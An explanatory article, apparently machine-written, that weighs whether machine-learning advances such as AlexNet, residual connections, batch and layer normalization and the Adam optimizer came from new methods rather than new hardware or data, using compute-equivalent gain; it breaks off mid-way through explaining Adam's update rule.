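# Machine-learning advances that arrived without new hardware or data

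## What would count as an advance without new hardware or data?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program acquires an ability from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. It has advanced very quickly since about 2012, while its inputs have also grown steeply, with faster chips, larger budgets, and bigger collections of text and images. Many people accept what we will call the input-driven account, the view that progress comes mainly from more compute (the amount of calculation), better hardware or more data, and that clever methods play a minor part.

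Critics of the input-driven account point to methods that seem to have improved results with hardware and data that were already available. They usually cite residual connections and normalization, which make very deep networks trainable; Adam, a rule for adjusting a network during training; diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step; AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players; and the inexpensive language models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Whether these cases are evidence against the account depends on what one counts as an input and how one measures improvement.

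### Networks, training and compute

A neural network is, in effect, a long formula with adjustable numbers in it. It consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the layer below by a weight, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function, such as replacing a negative sum with zero, and passes on the result. The weights, along with a few other adjustable constants, are the network's parameters. A network with random parameters produces noise, but good parameters can enable it to tell a leopard from a jaguar.

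Training is the search for good parameters. The training program shows the network a small batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that measures the model's error. For a network that labels photographs, the loss is high when the network gives a low probability to the right label. The program then works out the gradient, which states for every parameter how the loss would change if that parameter moved a little. Gradient descent shifts each parameter w a small step in the direction that lowers the loss L:

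w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The program repeats this with the next batch, often going through all the examples many times. A training run is the entire process, from random parameters to the finished model.

The unit of computation is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 with 60 million parameters, uses about 1.43 billion FLOP to label one image. During training, computing the gradient adds roughly twice that amount, for a total of about 4.3 billion FLOP per image. Training went through 1.2 million images 90 times, so the whole run took about 4.6 × 10^17 FLOP.

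Nearly all of that arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which breaks up into many small sums that do not depend on one another. An ordinary processor (CPU) can carry out any complicated sequence of instructions but is slow at this work, because data must pass through a narrow channel between the processor and its memory. A graphics processor (GPU), developed for video games and animation, does many simple sums at the same time. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) reports that a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores in 2012 to train a network that could recognise cats, and that a year later another team solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

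### What the input-driven accounts claim

The best-known statement comes from Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he concludes from seventy years of research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He argues that calculation gets cheaper so quickly that available compute grows enormously over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, and methods that can use it overtake those built on human knowledge of the problem. Researchers tend to build in such knowledge because they mostly work as if their compute were fixed. Sutton's examples are chess, where massive search beat the world champion in 1997 to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game; Go, where the same thing happened twenty years later;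 speech recognition, where statistical models beat methods based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract; and computer vision.

Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* is about which ideas last. He argues that they are the ones whose results keep improving as compute grows, though people often quote the essay as if he thought ideas didn't matter. Search and learning, the two methods he recommends, are ideas, and so is learning by self-play, which he credits with an important part in Go. He grants that if compute were constant, human knowledge would be one of the only ways to do better. The cases in dispute fall outside this contrast between general methods and human knowledge. A residual connection or a better training rule contains no knowledge of cats, grammar or Go, so it is as general as anything Sutton praises, yet its inventors offered it as an improvement at constant compute. *The Bitter Lesson*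 leaves open how much such methods contribute.

Hooker instead argues that an idea can win a "hardware lottery", succeeding because it suits the available software and hardware and not because it is better than the alternatives. Deep neural networks are the main example. Researchers had worked out backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing the gradient, by the 1960s, and later reinvented it twice. By 1989 they had combined it with the kind of network that AlexNet would use. Counting from the 1960s, wide acceptance took about three decades longer than the mathematics required, largely because CPUs could not train networks of many layers. Software also mattered, because until the mid-1990s students of AI learned LISP and Prolog, which suit logical rules but make neural networks awkward to write.

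On Hooker's view, then, hardware affects which ideas succeed, and worse ideas may win. Capsule networks, an image-recognition design that departs from the usual matrix multiplications, run tolerably on CPUs but very poorly on GPUs, so few people will ever find out how good they are. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) extends the warning to language models, citing AlexNet as a design that happened to suit the available hardware and text diffusion, a rival to today's Transformer networks, as one that may be losing because it doesn't. Hooker concedes that the thesis is hard to test because nobody can rerun history with different chips. Sutton and Hooker also agree less than they seem to. Sutton thinks cheap compute reveals which method is better, while Hooker thinks the winning method may simply have suited the hardware.

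Others put data first. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009), three researchers at Google, argued from speech recognition and machine translation that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less. Their models did little more than count short sequences of words in up to a trillion words of web text. They also described a threshold in a program, written by two other researchers, that removes an unwanted object from a photograph and fills the hole with material from other photographs. The same algorithm gave poor results with thousands of photographs to draw on and good results with millions.

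This is good evidence that data can matter more than a method's sophistication, but its scope is limited. Halevy and his colleagues were considering tasks for which people already produce many examples, such as translation. They also compared a simple method using a lot of data with an elaborate one using little, which doesn't show what happens when two methods get the same data.

Jack Morris pushed the view further in a 2025 essay, *There are no new ideas in AI*, which Freethink reprinted. He matches each of four breakthroughs on the way to current language models with a source of data that researchers had not used at scale before. Deep networks made it possible to learn from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and Transformers made it possible to learn from the text of the web. Training on human feedback added people's judgments of what good text is, and reasoning models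 added "verifiers", such as calculators and compilers, that can check an answer. He argues that the underlying mechanisms existed by the 1990s, and that researchers would have used some other design to learn from the web if nobody had invented the Transformer. As evidence he cites researchers who spent about a year adjusting an alternative design in hundreds of ways, until it performed about as well as a Transformer on the same data.

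The example supports less than Morris concludes from it. It shows that two designs can reach the same results, but one of them needed a year of work to do so, and equal results on equal data do not imply equal cost. Morris grants that research has made models cheaper, and names several techniques that did so. James Betker, then a researcher at OpenAI, made the same qualification while stating the most extreme version of the data view. In a passage that Willison reproduces on a weblog, Betker wrote that a model's behaviour depends on its dataset and "nothing else", but he was speaking of models with enough parameters and training time, and he described everything else as a means of delivering compute efficiently.

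The disagreement is tractable here because writers who attribute progress to inputs make claims about the results a method would eventually reach with unlimited time, money or examples. None of them denies that one method may reach the same result at a quarter of another's cost. In practice all training has limits, so that saving can determine who reaches the result and when.

### AlexNet, the model case

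No famous result fits the input-driven account better than AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built at the University of Toronto. In September 2012 they entered it in the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. AlexNet's first five guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of the photographs, and the runner-up's error rate was more than ten percentage points higher. According to the university, very few machine-learning researchers used neural networks before AlexNet, and almost all of them did afterwards.

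Little in AlexNet's design was new. It was a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the picture, and Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained one by backpropagation in 1989. AlexNet was essentially a far larger version of that network with some refinements: units that trained faster, dropout, which switches off random units so that the network does not merely memorise, and extra training images made by cropping and mirroring the originals.

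The available data and hardware had changed much more. Fei-Fei Li and her collaborators had been building ImageNet since 2007, and it held more than 14 million images that online workers had labelled by hand. Hinton had already turned down an older benchmark as too small. Nvidia had released CUDA, which let programmers use its graphics cards for general calculation. Krizhevsky trained the network on two of these cards, which cost about $500 each, in a bedroom at his parents' house. One run took five to six days.

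Even here, though, hardware and data do not explain everything. The other contestants had the same 1.2 million training images and could have bought the same two graphics cards, but they finished far behind because they used other methods. The winning entry did have some advantage in data, because two of the seven networks it averaged had first trained on a larger part of ImageNet. AlexNet differed from its 1989 ancestor mostly in hardware and data, but from its 2012 rivals mostly in method, although the method was old and almost nobody else had thought it worth enlarging.

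### New chips, more money, new data

The phrase "more compute" often covers changes with different causes. A new kind of hardware makes previously impractical calculations practical, as the GPU did for deep networks. More spending buys more existing chips or longer use of them. A laboratory that trains for ten times as long on the same machines uses ten times the compute without new hardware.

Compute budgets have grown much faster than chips have improved. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the compute budgets of notable models have risen 4.1-fold a year, which would multiply a budget by nearly 20,000 in seven years. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, accounts for only about an elevenfold improvement between 2012 and 2019, according to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural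 Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). Chips that specialise in matrix multiplication improved faster than that, but much of the remaining growth must have come from higher spending.

Compute can grow while data does not. Google Research's *Revisiting the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* reports that the largest training set for computer vision stayed the same size over five years in which GPUs and models both grew. Data can also improve without growing, when someone filters out bad examples. Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), therefore defines software progress as anything that lets a developer reach the same capability with less training compute, whether through better algorithms or better data. That definition suits forecasting how much compute a lab will need, but it is too broad for weighing ideas against inputs, because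 it would count a technique that depends on newly collected data as pure software progress.

By these distinctions, AlexNet depended heavily on a new kind of hardware and on new data but very little on spending, since its two graphics cards cost about $1,000.

### Compute-equivalent gain

To compare an idea with an increase in compute, one needs a common unit. Suppose that an old method needs 10^21 FLOP to bring the loss down to a certain level, and that a new method reaches the same level with 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP. The compute-equivalent gain of the new method is the ratio:

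10^21 ÷ (2.5 × 10^20) = 4

The old method would need four times the compute to match the new one. Compute budgets are growing 4.1-fold a year, so such a gain is equivalent to about one year of growth.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) train one model with the old method and another with the improvement, both using compute C, and compare their performance. They then estimate the compute C′ that the old method would have needed to match the better result. The gain is C′/C. In their example, C is 2.5 × 10^20 and C′ is 10^21, so the gain is 4. Gundlach and colleagues start from the old method's budget instead and write the gain as a function f(C), such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. The two formulas describe the same pair of runs, but writing the gain as a function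 allows it to vary with the budget. An advance is scale-independent if its gain stays about the same for small and large training runs, and scale-dependent if its gain grows with the size of the run, as it does for some advances.

The measure has several weak points. It requires the old method to be at its best for the compute it uses, and a carelessly prepared baseline makes any new method look good. The ratio has no finite value if the old method can never reach the new level, however long it trains. The measure also counts FLOP rather than seconds or dollars, so a method may save arithmetic and still run slowly if its operations suit the chip poorly, as happens with capsule networks on a GPU.

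The choice of test matters most. Davidson and colleagues estimated the compute-equivalent gain from InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further on human examples and ratings, using about 0.31% of the compute of the original run. The gain was more than 3,900 on tests of following instructions, but there was none on many other language benchmarks. Morris counts InstructGPT as the third of his four breakthroughs and credits it to a new source of data. So a huge compute-equivalent gain shows that compute was not the cause, but it cannot by itself show how much of the improvement came from the method and how much from the human judgments that the method used.

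### The questions to put to each case

A single ratio is therefore not enough to sort ideas from inputs. Four questions do most of the remaining work.

1. Did the method run on machines and data that rivals already had?
2. Could older or smaller machines have run it?
3. Does its gain grow with compute?
4. How much experiment compute (the compute spent on finding and testing a method, as opposed to using it) went into finding it?

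If rivals had the same machines and data, unequal inputs cannot explain why one team succeeded. The age of the hardware also matters, because the method may have been impractical on earlier machines. If it would have run well ten years earlier, only the idea was missing. Credit is harder to assign when a gain grows with compute, because the idea is real but its value depends on somebody else's compute budget. And a technique that takes no extra compute to use may have taken a great deal to find, if its discoverers had to try hundreds of variants at full size.

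AlexNet is a mixed case, even though it is the standard example of an advance driven by new hardware and data. Its rivals had the same contest images and could have bought the same graphics cards, but older machines would have been too slow. A similar network from 2011 ran 60 times faster on a GPU than on a CPU, and at that ratio each AlexNet training run would have taken most of a year instead of five or six days. Even with GPUs, Krizhevsky had to split the network between two cards because it did not fit into the memory of one. AlexNet's advantage also seems to have grown with scale, since neural networks did no better than other methods on the smaller datasets and slower machines of the 1990s and 2000s.

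The University of Toronto reports that Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network on the same computer. Running continuously, that computer could have completed about 65 full-length training runs in a year, using about 3 × 10^19 FLOP.

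## Did residual connections and normalization depend on new hardware?

After AlexNet, image classifiers improved mainly by becoming deeper. AlexNet has eight layers with weights, and by 2015 the best results on ImageNet came from networks with sixteen to thirty. Each added layer requires more compute, so this trend fitted the input-driven account. But past about twenty layers, adding more often made a network worse. Two methods published in 2015 overcame this problem while adding very little arithmetic. Batch normalization rescales the numbers passing between layers, and residual connections let those numbers skip layers.

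### Why deep networks were hard to train

Backpropagation works out the gradient from the last layer back to the first, using the chain rule of calculus. Consider a toy network of fifty layers with one unit in each, and let d₁ to d₅₀ stand for how strongly each layer's output responds to a small change in its input. The gradient that reaches the bottom is the gradient at the top times all fifty of these derivatives:

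∂L/∂x₁ = ∂L/∂x₅₁ · d₅₀ · d₄₉ · … · d₁

If every d is 0.8, the product is about 0.000014 and the lower layers hardly learn. This is the vanishing gradient problem. If every d is 1.2, the product is about 9,100 and a single update moves the parameters much too far. This is the exploding gradient problem. Older networks were especially prone to vanishing gradients because they used the sigmoid, an S-shaped function whose slope never exceeds 0.25.

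By 2015 researchers had largely dealt with this problem by replacing the sigmoid with the function that sets negative sums to zero, and by choosing random starting weights so that signals neither grew nor shrank on their way through the network. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, then described a different obstacle. At Microsoft Research they trained "plain" networks, ordinary stacks of convolutional layers, on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories. A 56-layer network had a higher error than a 20-layer one, even on the training images. Overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples and fails on new ones, cannot explain this result.

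The result is odd because the 56-layer network could in principle match the 20-layer one by copying its layers and letting the other 36 pass their input through unchanged. Gradient descent did not find this solution. More compute did not help either. Kaiming He's group trained for three times as many steps on ImageNet and saw the same degradation.

### The residual block

Their remedy was to make "pass the input through unchanged" the easy case. A residual block computes

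y = x + F(x)

where F is a small stack of two or three ordinary layers, and a shortcut (or skip connection) carries x around them to be added at the end. If a block should turn 5.0 into 5.1, F has to learn only the difference of 0.1. If the block should do nothing, training has only to push the weights in F towards zero. The shortcut has no parameters, and the addition costs almost nothing.

The shortcut also changes the chain-rule calculation. The derivative of y with respect to x is 1 + F′(x), so over fifty blocks the gradient becomes

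∂L/∂x₁ = ∂L/∂x₅₁ · (1 + F′₅₀) · (1 + F′₄₉) · … · (1 + F′₁)

If every F′ is 0.01, the derivatives in a plain network would multiply to 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but here the product is 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.6. Multiplying out the brackets always gives one term equal to 1, which comes from the path that goes through no weights. In *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), the same group derived this for full-sized layers. The gradient could vanish only if the remaining terms came to about −1 for every example in a batch, which they thought unlikely. The shortcut doesn't prevent the gradient from exploding, since an F′ of 0.2 in every block would bring back the factor of 9,100. In practice, the blocks in their networks made small changes, and each layer's change was smaller in deeper networks.

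Kaiming He and colleagues argued in 2015 against vanishing gradients as the cause of degradation. Their plain networks already used batch normalization, and the gradients they measured had healthy sizes. They suspected that deep plain networks learn extremely slowly, but left the cause open. The calculation explains why a gradient survives hundreds of layers, but does not fully explain why a plain network of 34 layers does badly.

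The gradient formula predicts that altering the shortcuts can make training harder. If each shortcut multiplies its signal by a factor λ, the 1 in the formula is replaced by the product of all the λs. The 110-layer network has 54 blocks, so with λ = 0.9 the product is about 0.003. The 2016 experiments were consistent with this. With an unaltered shortcut, the network's error on CIFAR-10 was 6.61%. Halving both the shortcut and F raised it to 12.35%, and putting a learned convolution on the shortcut raised it to 12.22%. That convolution could have learned to copy its input, so the altered network could represent everything the original could. Its training error was still higher, so the difficulty was again in finding a good solution.

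### Plain and residual networks with the same compute

Because the shortcut adds almost no parameters or computation, Kaiming He and colleagues could compare plain and residual networks with the same depth, width, parameter count and operation count. On ImageNet, the 18-layer plain network put the wrong label first for 27.94% of photographs and the residual one for 27.88%, so final accuracy was about the same, though the residual network learned faster early on. At 34 layers, the plain network's error rose to 28.54% and the residual network's fell to 25.03%. On CIFAR-10, the residual networks' error fell steadily from 8.75% at 20 layers to 6.43% at 110, while the plain 110-layer network's error was above 60%.

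"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" also reports a test with 1,202 layers. The network trained smoothly and its training error fell below 0.1%, but its test error was 7.93%, worse than at 110 layers. The paper attributes this to overfitting, since the network had 19.4 million parameters and only 50,000 training images. The limit was now the amount of data rather than the difficulty of training deep networks.

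The largest ImageNet network in "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" had 152 layers and used 11.3 billion operations per image. The VGG networks, which had come second in the 2014 contest, used 15.3 billion with 16 layers and 19.6 billion with 19. (These figures count a multiplication and the addition after it as one operation, so they need doubling for comparison with AlexNet's 1.43 billion FLOP.) The plain 34-layer network, which had no shortcuts, used 3.6 billion operations and came within half a percentage point of VGG-16's top-1 error, so most of the reduction in computation relative to VGG came from a leaner layout and batch normalization. The shortcuts made it worthwhile to use the saved computation for more layers.

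The averaged predictions of six residual networks, two of them with 152 layers, won the 2015 ImageNet contest. The right label was missing from their first five guesses on 3.57% of photographs, compared with 6.66% for the 2014 winner. Training a 152-layer network for the maximum of 600,000 steps, with 256 images per step, takes about 10¹⁹ FLOP, some twenty times as much as AlexNet. Computing resources had therefore grown since 2012, but not since VGG. "Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks" (2016) reports that a 200-layer residual network took about three weeks to train on eight GPUs, on a par with the VGG networks.

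### Highway Networks and older shortcuts

Shortcuts themselves were not new. Some early networks had a direct connection from input to output, and the LSTM, published in 1997, carries information across many time steps along a path that learned gates control. The closest precursor applied that idea to depth. Seven months before the residual network, Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, proposed layers of the form

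y = H(x) · T(x) + x · (1 − T(x))

Here H is the ordinary layer and T is a gate, a second learned layer with outputs between 0 and 1. The layer copies its input when T = 0 and behaves like a plain layer when T = 1. The gates start mostly closed so that an untrained network passes signals through almost unchanged.

Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber tested plain and highway networks of 10, 20, 50 and 100 layers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The two versions had roughly equal numbers of parameters, and they tried forty random choices of settings for each. The plain networks trained worse as they got deeper, but the 100-layer highway network trained about as well as the 10-layer plain one. The researchers added in a fuller account, *Training Very Deep Networks* (2015), that training did not stall even in trial networks of more than 1,000 layers.

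The highway work lacked evidence that great depth improves results on new images. Its best network on CIFAR-10 had 19 layers, and a thinner one with 32 layers did worse. Kaiming He's group later matched the 19-layer error of about 7.5% with a 32-layer residual network that had a fifth as many parameters. The gates also require extra weights and can close the path that they are supposed to keep open. When the 2016 paper put highway-style gates into the 110-layer residual network, the best error rose from 6.61% to 8.70%, and training failed for some starting values of the gates. The designers of the competing method ran these tests, but they did search for the gates' best starting value. The advance over Highway Networks thus came largely from removing the gate so that the shortcut stayed open.

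### Batch normalization, step by step

Researchers had known since the 1990s that a network learns faster if its inputs have an average of zero and a standard spread. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) extended this to the inputs of every layer. The weights of earlier layers change at every training step, so the typical size and range of a layer's inputs drift, and the layer has to keep adapting. Ioffe and Szegedy called this drift "internal covariate shift" and set out to reduce it.

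For each unit, the method takes the values x₁ to x_m that the unit produces for the m examples in the current batch, and does the following:

1. Compute their mean, μ.
2. Compute their variance, σ², the average squared distance from the mean.
3. Rescale each value: x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
4. Output y = γx̂ + β, where γ and β are two new parameters that training adjusts like any others.

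If a unit gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the four examples in a batch, the mean and variance are both 5. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the square root of the variance gives about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. A learned scale and shift then let the network undo this rescaling where that would help. The gradient calculation must also go through the mean and variance. When Ioffe and Szegedy left them out of it, the weights grew without improving the loss, because the normalization cancelled each update. After training, fixed averages from the training data replace the batch's statistics, so the label for one photograph does not depend on the others in the batch.

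Multiplying all of a layer's weights by ten leaves its normalized output the same and makes the gradient for those weights ten times smaller. Weights therefore grow more slowly as they get larger, and training can take much bigger steps without diverging.

Ioffe and Szegedy measured the effect of batch normalization on a version of Inception, Google's image classifier, by counting the training steps needed to reach the original network's best accuracy on ImageNet.

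| Network | Steps to reach 72.2% | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| With batch normalization only | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| With further changes and 5 times the learning rate | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
| With further changes and 30 times the learning rate | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

"Batch Normalization" reports that a modified Inception network matched the original's accuracy in 14 times fewer steps. Normalization alone gave a factor of 2.3. The rest came after raising the learning rate, removing dropout, weakening the penalty on large weights and shuffling the images more thoroughly, among other changes. Some of this further gain is also due to normalization, because the original Inception's weights overflowed when its learning rate was raised fivefold. Better shuffling, worth about one percentage point of accuracy, might have helped the original network as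 well. The compute-equivalent gain at the old accuracy is therefore at least 2 and perhaps as much as 14, provided that a step takes about the same compute with and without normalization. At 74.8% the ratio has no finite value, since the original network never reached that accuracy.

### The dispute over why it works

Batch normalization spread quickly, but the original explanation, that it works by reducing shifts in each layer's inputs (covariate shift), did not last. *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (Santurkar et al., 2018) compared three versions of a VGG network: one without normalization, one with it, and one whose normalized values were deliberately disturbed so that each layer's inputs shifted again. The disturbed network had more covariate shift than the one without normalization, yet it trained better. If the benefit came from reducing the shift, the disturbance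 should have eliminated it.

They proposed instead that normalization smooths the loss as a function of the parameters. When the loss is smooth, the gradient at one point remains a good guide for some distance around it, so training can safely take long steps. Other ways of rescaling the values gave networks similar smoothness and speed, sometimes with more covariate shift than before. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) gives a second account, in which normalization separates the length of a weight vector from its direction so that training can adjust each on its own. The paper accepts the evidence against covariate shift and points to weight normalization, which separates length from direction explicitly and speeds up training in much the same way. The two accounts are compatible, and neither relies on covariate shift, the original motivation for batch normalization.

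### Layer normalization and RMSNorm

Batch normalization adjusts each example using a mean and variance computed across its batch, which causes problems when batches are small or when the examples are texts of different lengths. Layer normalization, which Ba, Kiros and Hinton introduced in 2016, applies the same formula to one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using the mean and variance of the numbers that describe that token. The calculation is the same in training and in use, and it works for a batch of one. Layer normalization became standard in the Transformer.

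RMSNorm, from 2019, skips subtracting the mean and only divides by the root mean square. The values 2, 4, 6 and 8 have a root mean square of about 5.5, so they become 0.37, 0.73, 1.10 and 1.46. LLaMA, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek's models all use RMSNorm, according to *Transformers without Normalization* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

Normalization accounts for a tiny share of a model's FLOP but a larger share of its running time. When Zhu and colleagues timed a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on an Nvidia H100, the RMSNorm layers took 8.3 of the 42.6 seconds needed for 100 training passes.

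### Doing without shortcuts

Very deep networks can be trained without residual connections, but doing so has taken more computation, which supports calling the connections an advance. Starting in 2018, researchers trained very deep convolutional networks without them by choosing the starting weights carefully, but training was much slower. A later method matched residual networks on ImageNet, but only when trained with a strong second-order optimizer, which estimates how the gradient itself changes and so does more calculation per step.

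Transformers are even harder to train without shortcuts. Attention lets each position in a text draw on the others by a kind of averaging, so repeating it through many layers without shortcuts leaves all the positions with the same content. In *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts*, Bobby He, Martens and colleagues (2023) prevented this by setting the initial attention so that nearby positions stay similar and distant ones stay distinct through all the layers. Their deep Transformers, with neither shortcuts nor normalization, took about five times as many steps to reach the training loss of standard ones. With shortcuts but no normalization, the same methods matched the standard speed. In that setting, then, shortcuts gave a compute-equivalent gain of about 5, and careful initialization could replace normalization.

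Later results support this. *Can an MLP Absorb Its Own Skip Connection Exactly?* (2026) shows how much larger the feedforward part of a Transformer must be to reproduce its output exactly without the shortcut. If it has N units and processes d numbers per token, it generally needs a minimum of d extra units. N is commonly 4d, so that is about a quarter more. The paper also cites experiments on image Transformers in which the feedforward parts trained tolerably without a shortcut but the attention parts failed altogether.

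*The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) finds that shortcuts cause occasional extreme values inside a model, which make it harder to store the model's numbers with fewer bits. Its method for training without shortcuts again relies on special starting weights and second-order optimization. The resulting models compress better but are less accurate.

### Doing without normalization

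Normalization has proved easier to replace. Researchers at DeepMind trained strong residual image classifiers without it in 2021, though they needed adjusted starting weights, constraints on the weights, a limit on the size of gradients and heavy alteration of the training images. Zhu and colleagues, whose group included Kaiming He and Yann LeCun, found something much simpler. They noticed that layer normalization, plotted over many tokens, maps inputs to outputs along an S-shaped curve: it leaves ordinary values nearly proportional and squashes extreme ones. So they replaced it with a fixed S-shaped function called Dynamic Tanh:

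DyT(x) = γ · tanh(αx) + β

"Transformers without Normalization" replaces each normalization layer with a tanh function whose learned parameter α scales the input, so no step computes a mean or variance. The paper compares this function with RMSNorm in LLaMA models of 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, each trained on 200 billion tokens. At each size, the final losses differed by at most 0.01, and the average scores on fifteen language tests were the same to three decimal places. Training the 7-billion-parameter model took 8.2% less time with the tanh function.

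Language models with Dynamic Tanh were sensitive to the starting value of α, and larger models needed smaller values, so Zhu and colleagues tuned it for each size with trial runs on 30 billion tokens, 15% of the length of a full run. An image Transformer with α but no squashing function reached 61% accuracy and then broke down. In the trained networks, α settled near one divided by the spread of the incoming values, roughly the factor that normalization would have applied. Dynamic Tanh did poorly as a direct substitute for batch normalization in classic residual networks. Deep networks apparently need some way to keep their values in range, and normalization is one of several that work.

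*Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) reports a large-scale search for better functions to replace normalization. The search produced Derf, a shifted curve from the same S-shaped family as tanh, which beat layer normalization, RMSNorm and Dynamic Tanh on tasks that included image recognition, speech and DNA sequences. Further training can also remove normalization from an already trained model, GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, but this raises the model's loss by about 0.03.

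### New forms of the residual connection

For about a decade, the formula y = x + F(x) hardly changed, while nearly everything inside F did. The formula itself has now begun to change. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) criticizes the plain sum because it gives every earlier layer the same weight, lets later layers read only the running total, and makes each new contribution smaller relative to that total as depth grows.

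Hyper-connections, proposed in 2024, replace the single running total of a residual network with several parallel streams, usually four. Each layer reads a learned mixture of the streams and writes its result back to all of them in learned proportions. Between layers, a learned matrix, 4 × 4 when there are four streams, mixes them. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues at DeepSeek, 2025) reported that all these components together lowered the loss by 0.027, and the mixing matrix alone by 0.022.

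The matrix also brings back the old problem with λ. Over many layers, the shortcut's contribution is the product of all the mixing matrices, and nothing keeps that product near the identity, the matrix that leaves its input unchanged. In a model with 27 billion parameters, Xie and colleagues measured amplification of up to 3,000 times, and the loss jumped after about 12,000 steps. Their manifold-constrained version, mHC, requires each matrix to have no negative entries and every row and column to add up to 1. Such a matrix can move content between streams without changing their total, and the product of any number of such matrices has the same property. The training program enforces the rule by alternately rescaling the rows and columns until both add up to 1.

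Hardware matters more for hyper-connections than it did for residual connections in 2015. Hyper-connections add few FLOP, but with four streams each layer must read about ten times as many numbers from memory as it would for a simple addition. Xie and colleagues rewrote the low-level code and recomputed some values instead of storing them, which cut the extra training time to 6.7%. DeepSeek has since adopted the method in its main models (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026), and *Motif 3* (2026) reports a modified version with four streams.

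Attention Residuals, from the team behind the Kimi models, instead give each layer a weighted average of all earlier layers' outputs (*Depth Memory*, 2026). The weights add up to 1 and depend on the content, so layer 3 can get a large weight and layer 20 almost none. This again takes extra memory, because the earlier outputs have to stay available. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that a naive version needs three times the usual storage during training, and avoids this by grouping layers into blocks of eight and recomputing part of the rest. In *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026), one of the newest proposals, a layer also receives what deeper layers produced for the previous token.

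### Rivals' machines, older machines and scale

Both methods ran on hardware and data that rivals already had. Kaiming He's group at Microsoft used the contest's 1.28 million training images and hardware comparable to what VGG had needed, and the Highway team came close to the same idea using graphics cards that Nvidia had donated. Ioffe and Szegedy used a large distributed system at Google that most laboratories could not have matched, but they also used it to train the unnormalized network in their comparison. Batch normalization does not need such a system, and He's group used the method in all its residual networks by the end of the year.

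Smaller and older machines could have run residual connections and normalization well enough to show that they worked. The layer sizes of the 110-layer residual network for CIFAR-10, a dataset from 2009, imply about half a billion FLOP per image. Training went through about 8 million images, so the total was near 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than a thirtieth of an AlexNet run. That would have taken about four hours at the speed of Krizhevsky's two graphics cards, and about nine days on a CPU sixty times slower. Batch normalization could have come earlier still. Ioffe and Szegedy's first demonstration used a network with three small hidden layers on MNIST, which dates from 1998, and needed only about 2 × 10¹² FLOP. A processor doing 100 million operations a second would have finished in five or six hours. The winning ImageNet results did need newer hardware, since training a 152-layer network would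 have taken about four months on Krizhevsky's computer, if it had fitted into memory at all.

The gain from residual connections grows with compute when the extra compute is used to add layers. It was close to zero at 18 layers and 3.5 percentage points at 34, and at 110 layers the plain network barely worked. This dependence on scale helps to explain why nobody missed residual connections much when networks had eight layers. They became more valuable because GPUs had made deep networks practical to train.

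There is less evidence on how the benefit of batch normalization changes with scale. Ioffe and Szegedy argued that small changes in the weights amplify as a network gets deeper, so normalization should help more in deeper networks, but they counted training steps for only one size of Inception. The LLaMA experiments cover a tenfold range of model sizes, but they compare two ways of keeping values in range and do not measure how much either improves on using neither.

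## How much can better training methods gain on the same machine and the same data?

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. Unlike residual connections and normalization, it doesn't change the network itself. Researchers can swap one optimizer for another in a few lines of code and repeat the training on the same machine with the same examples, so comparing optimizers is a fairly clean test of how much a better method alone can gain. Adam, introduced in December 2014, became the standard optimizer for language models. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024, is the first to replace it in several large training runs.

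### Adam's update rule

Gradient descent multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate, which works badly when gradients differ greatly in size. With a learning rate of 0.002, a parameter whose gradient is 0.5 moves by 0.001, and one whose gradient is 0.0005 moves by 0.000001. A rate high enough for the second parameter would move the first one much too far. Gradients are also noisy, since each batch is a small sample of the data.

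Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, handled both problems with two running averages for each parameter. If g is the gradient at step t, the rule first updates

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

The first average, m, tracks the gradient itself, so random ups and downs partly cancel. This device, called momentum, is older than Adam. The second average, v, tracks the squared gradient, so its square root measures how large the gradient typically is. With the suggested settings, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, m mostly reflects the last ten steps and v the last thousand. Both averages start at zero and are therefore too small at first. Adam corrects this bias and then moves the parameter w:

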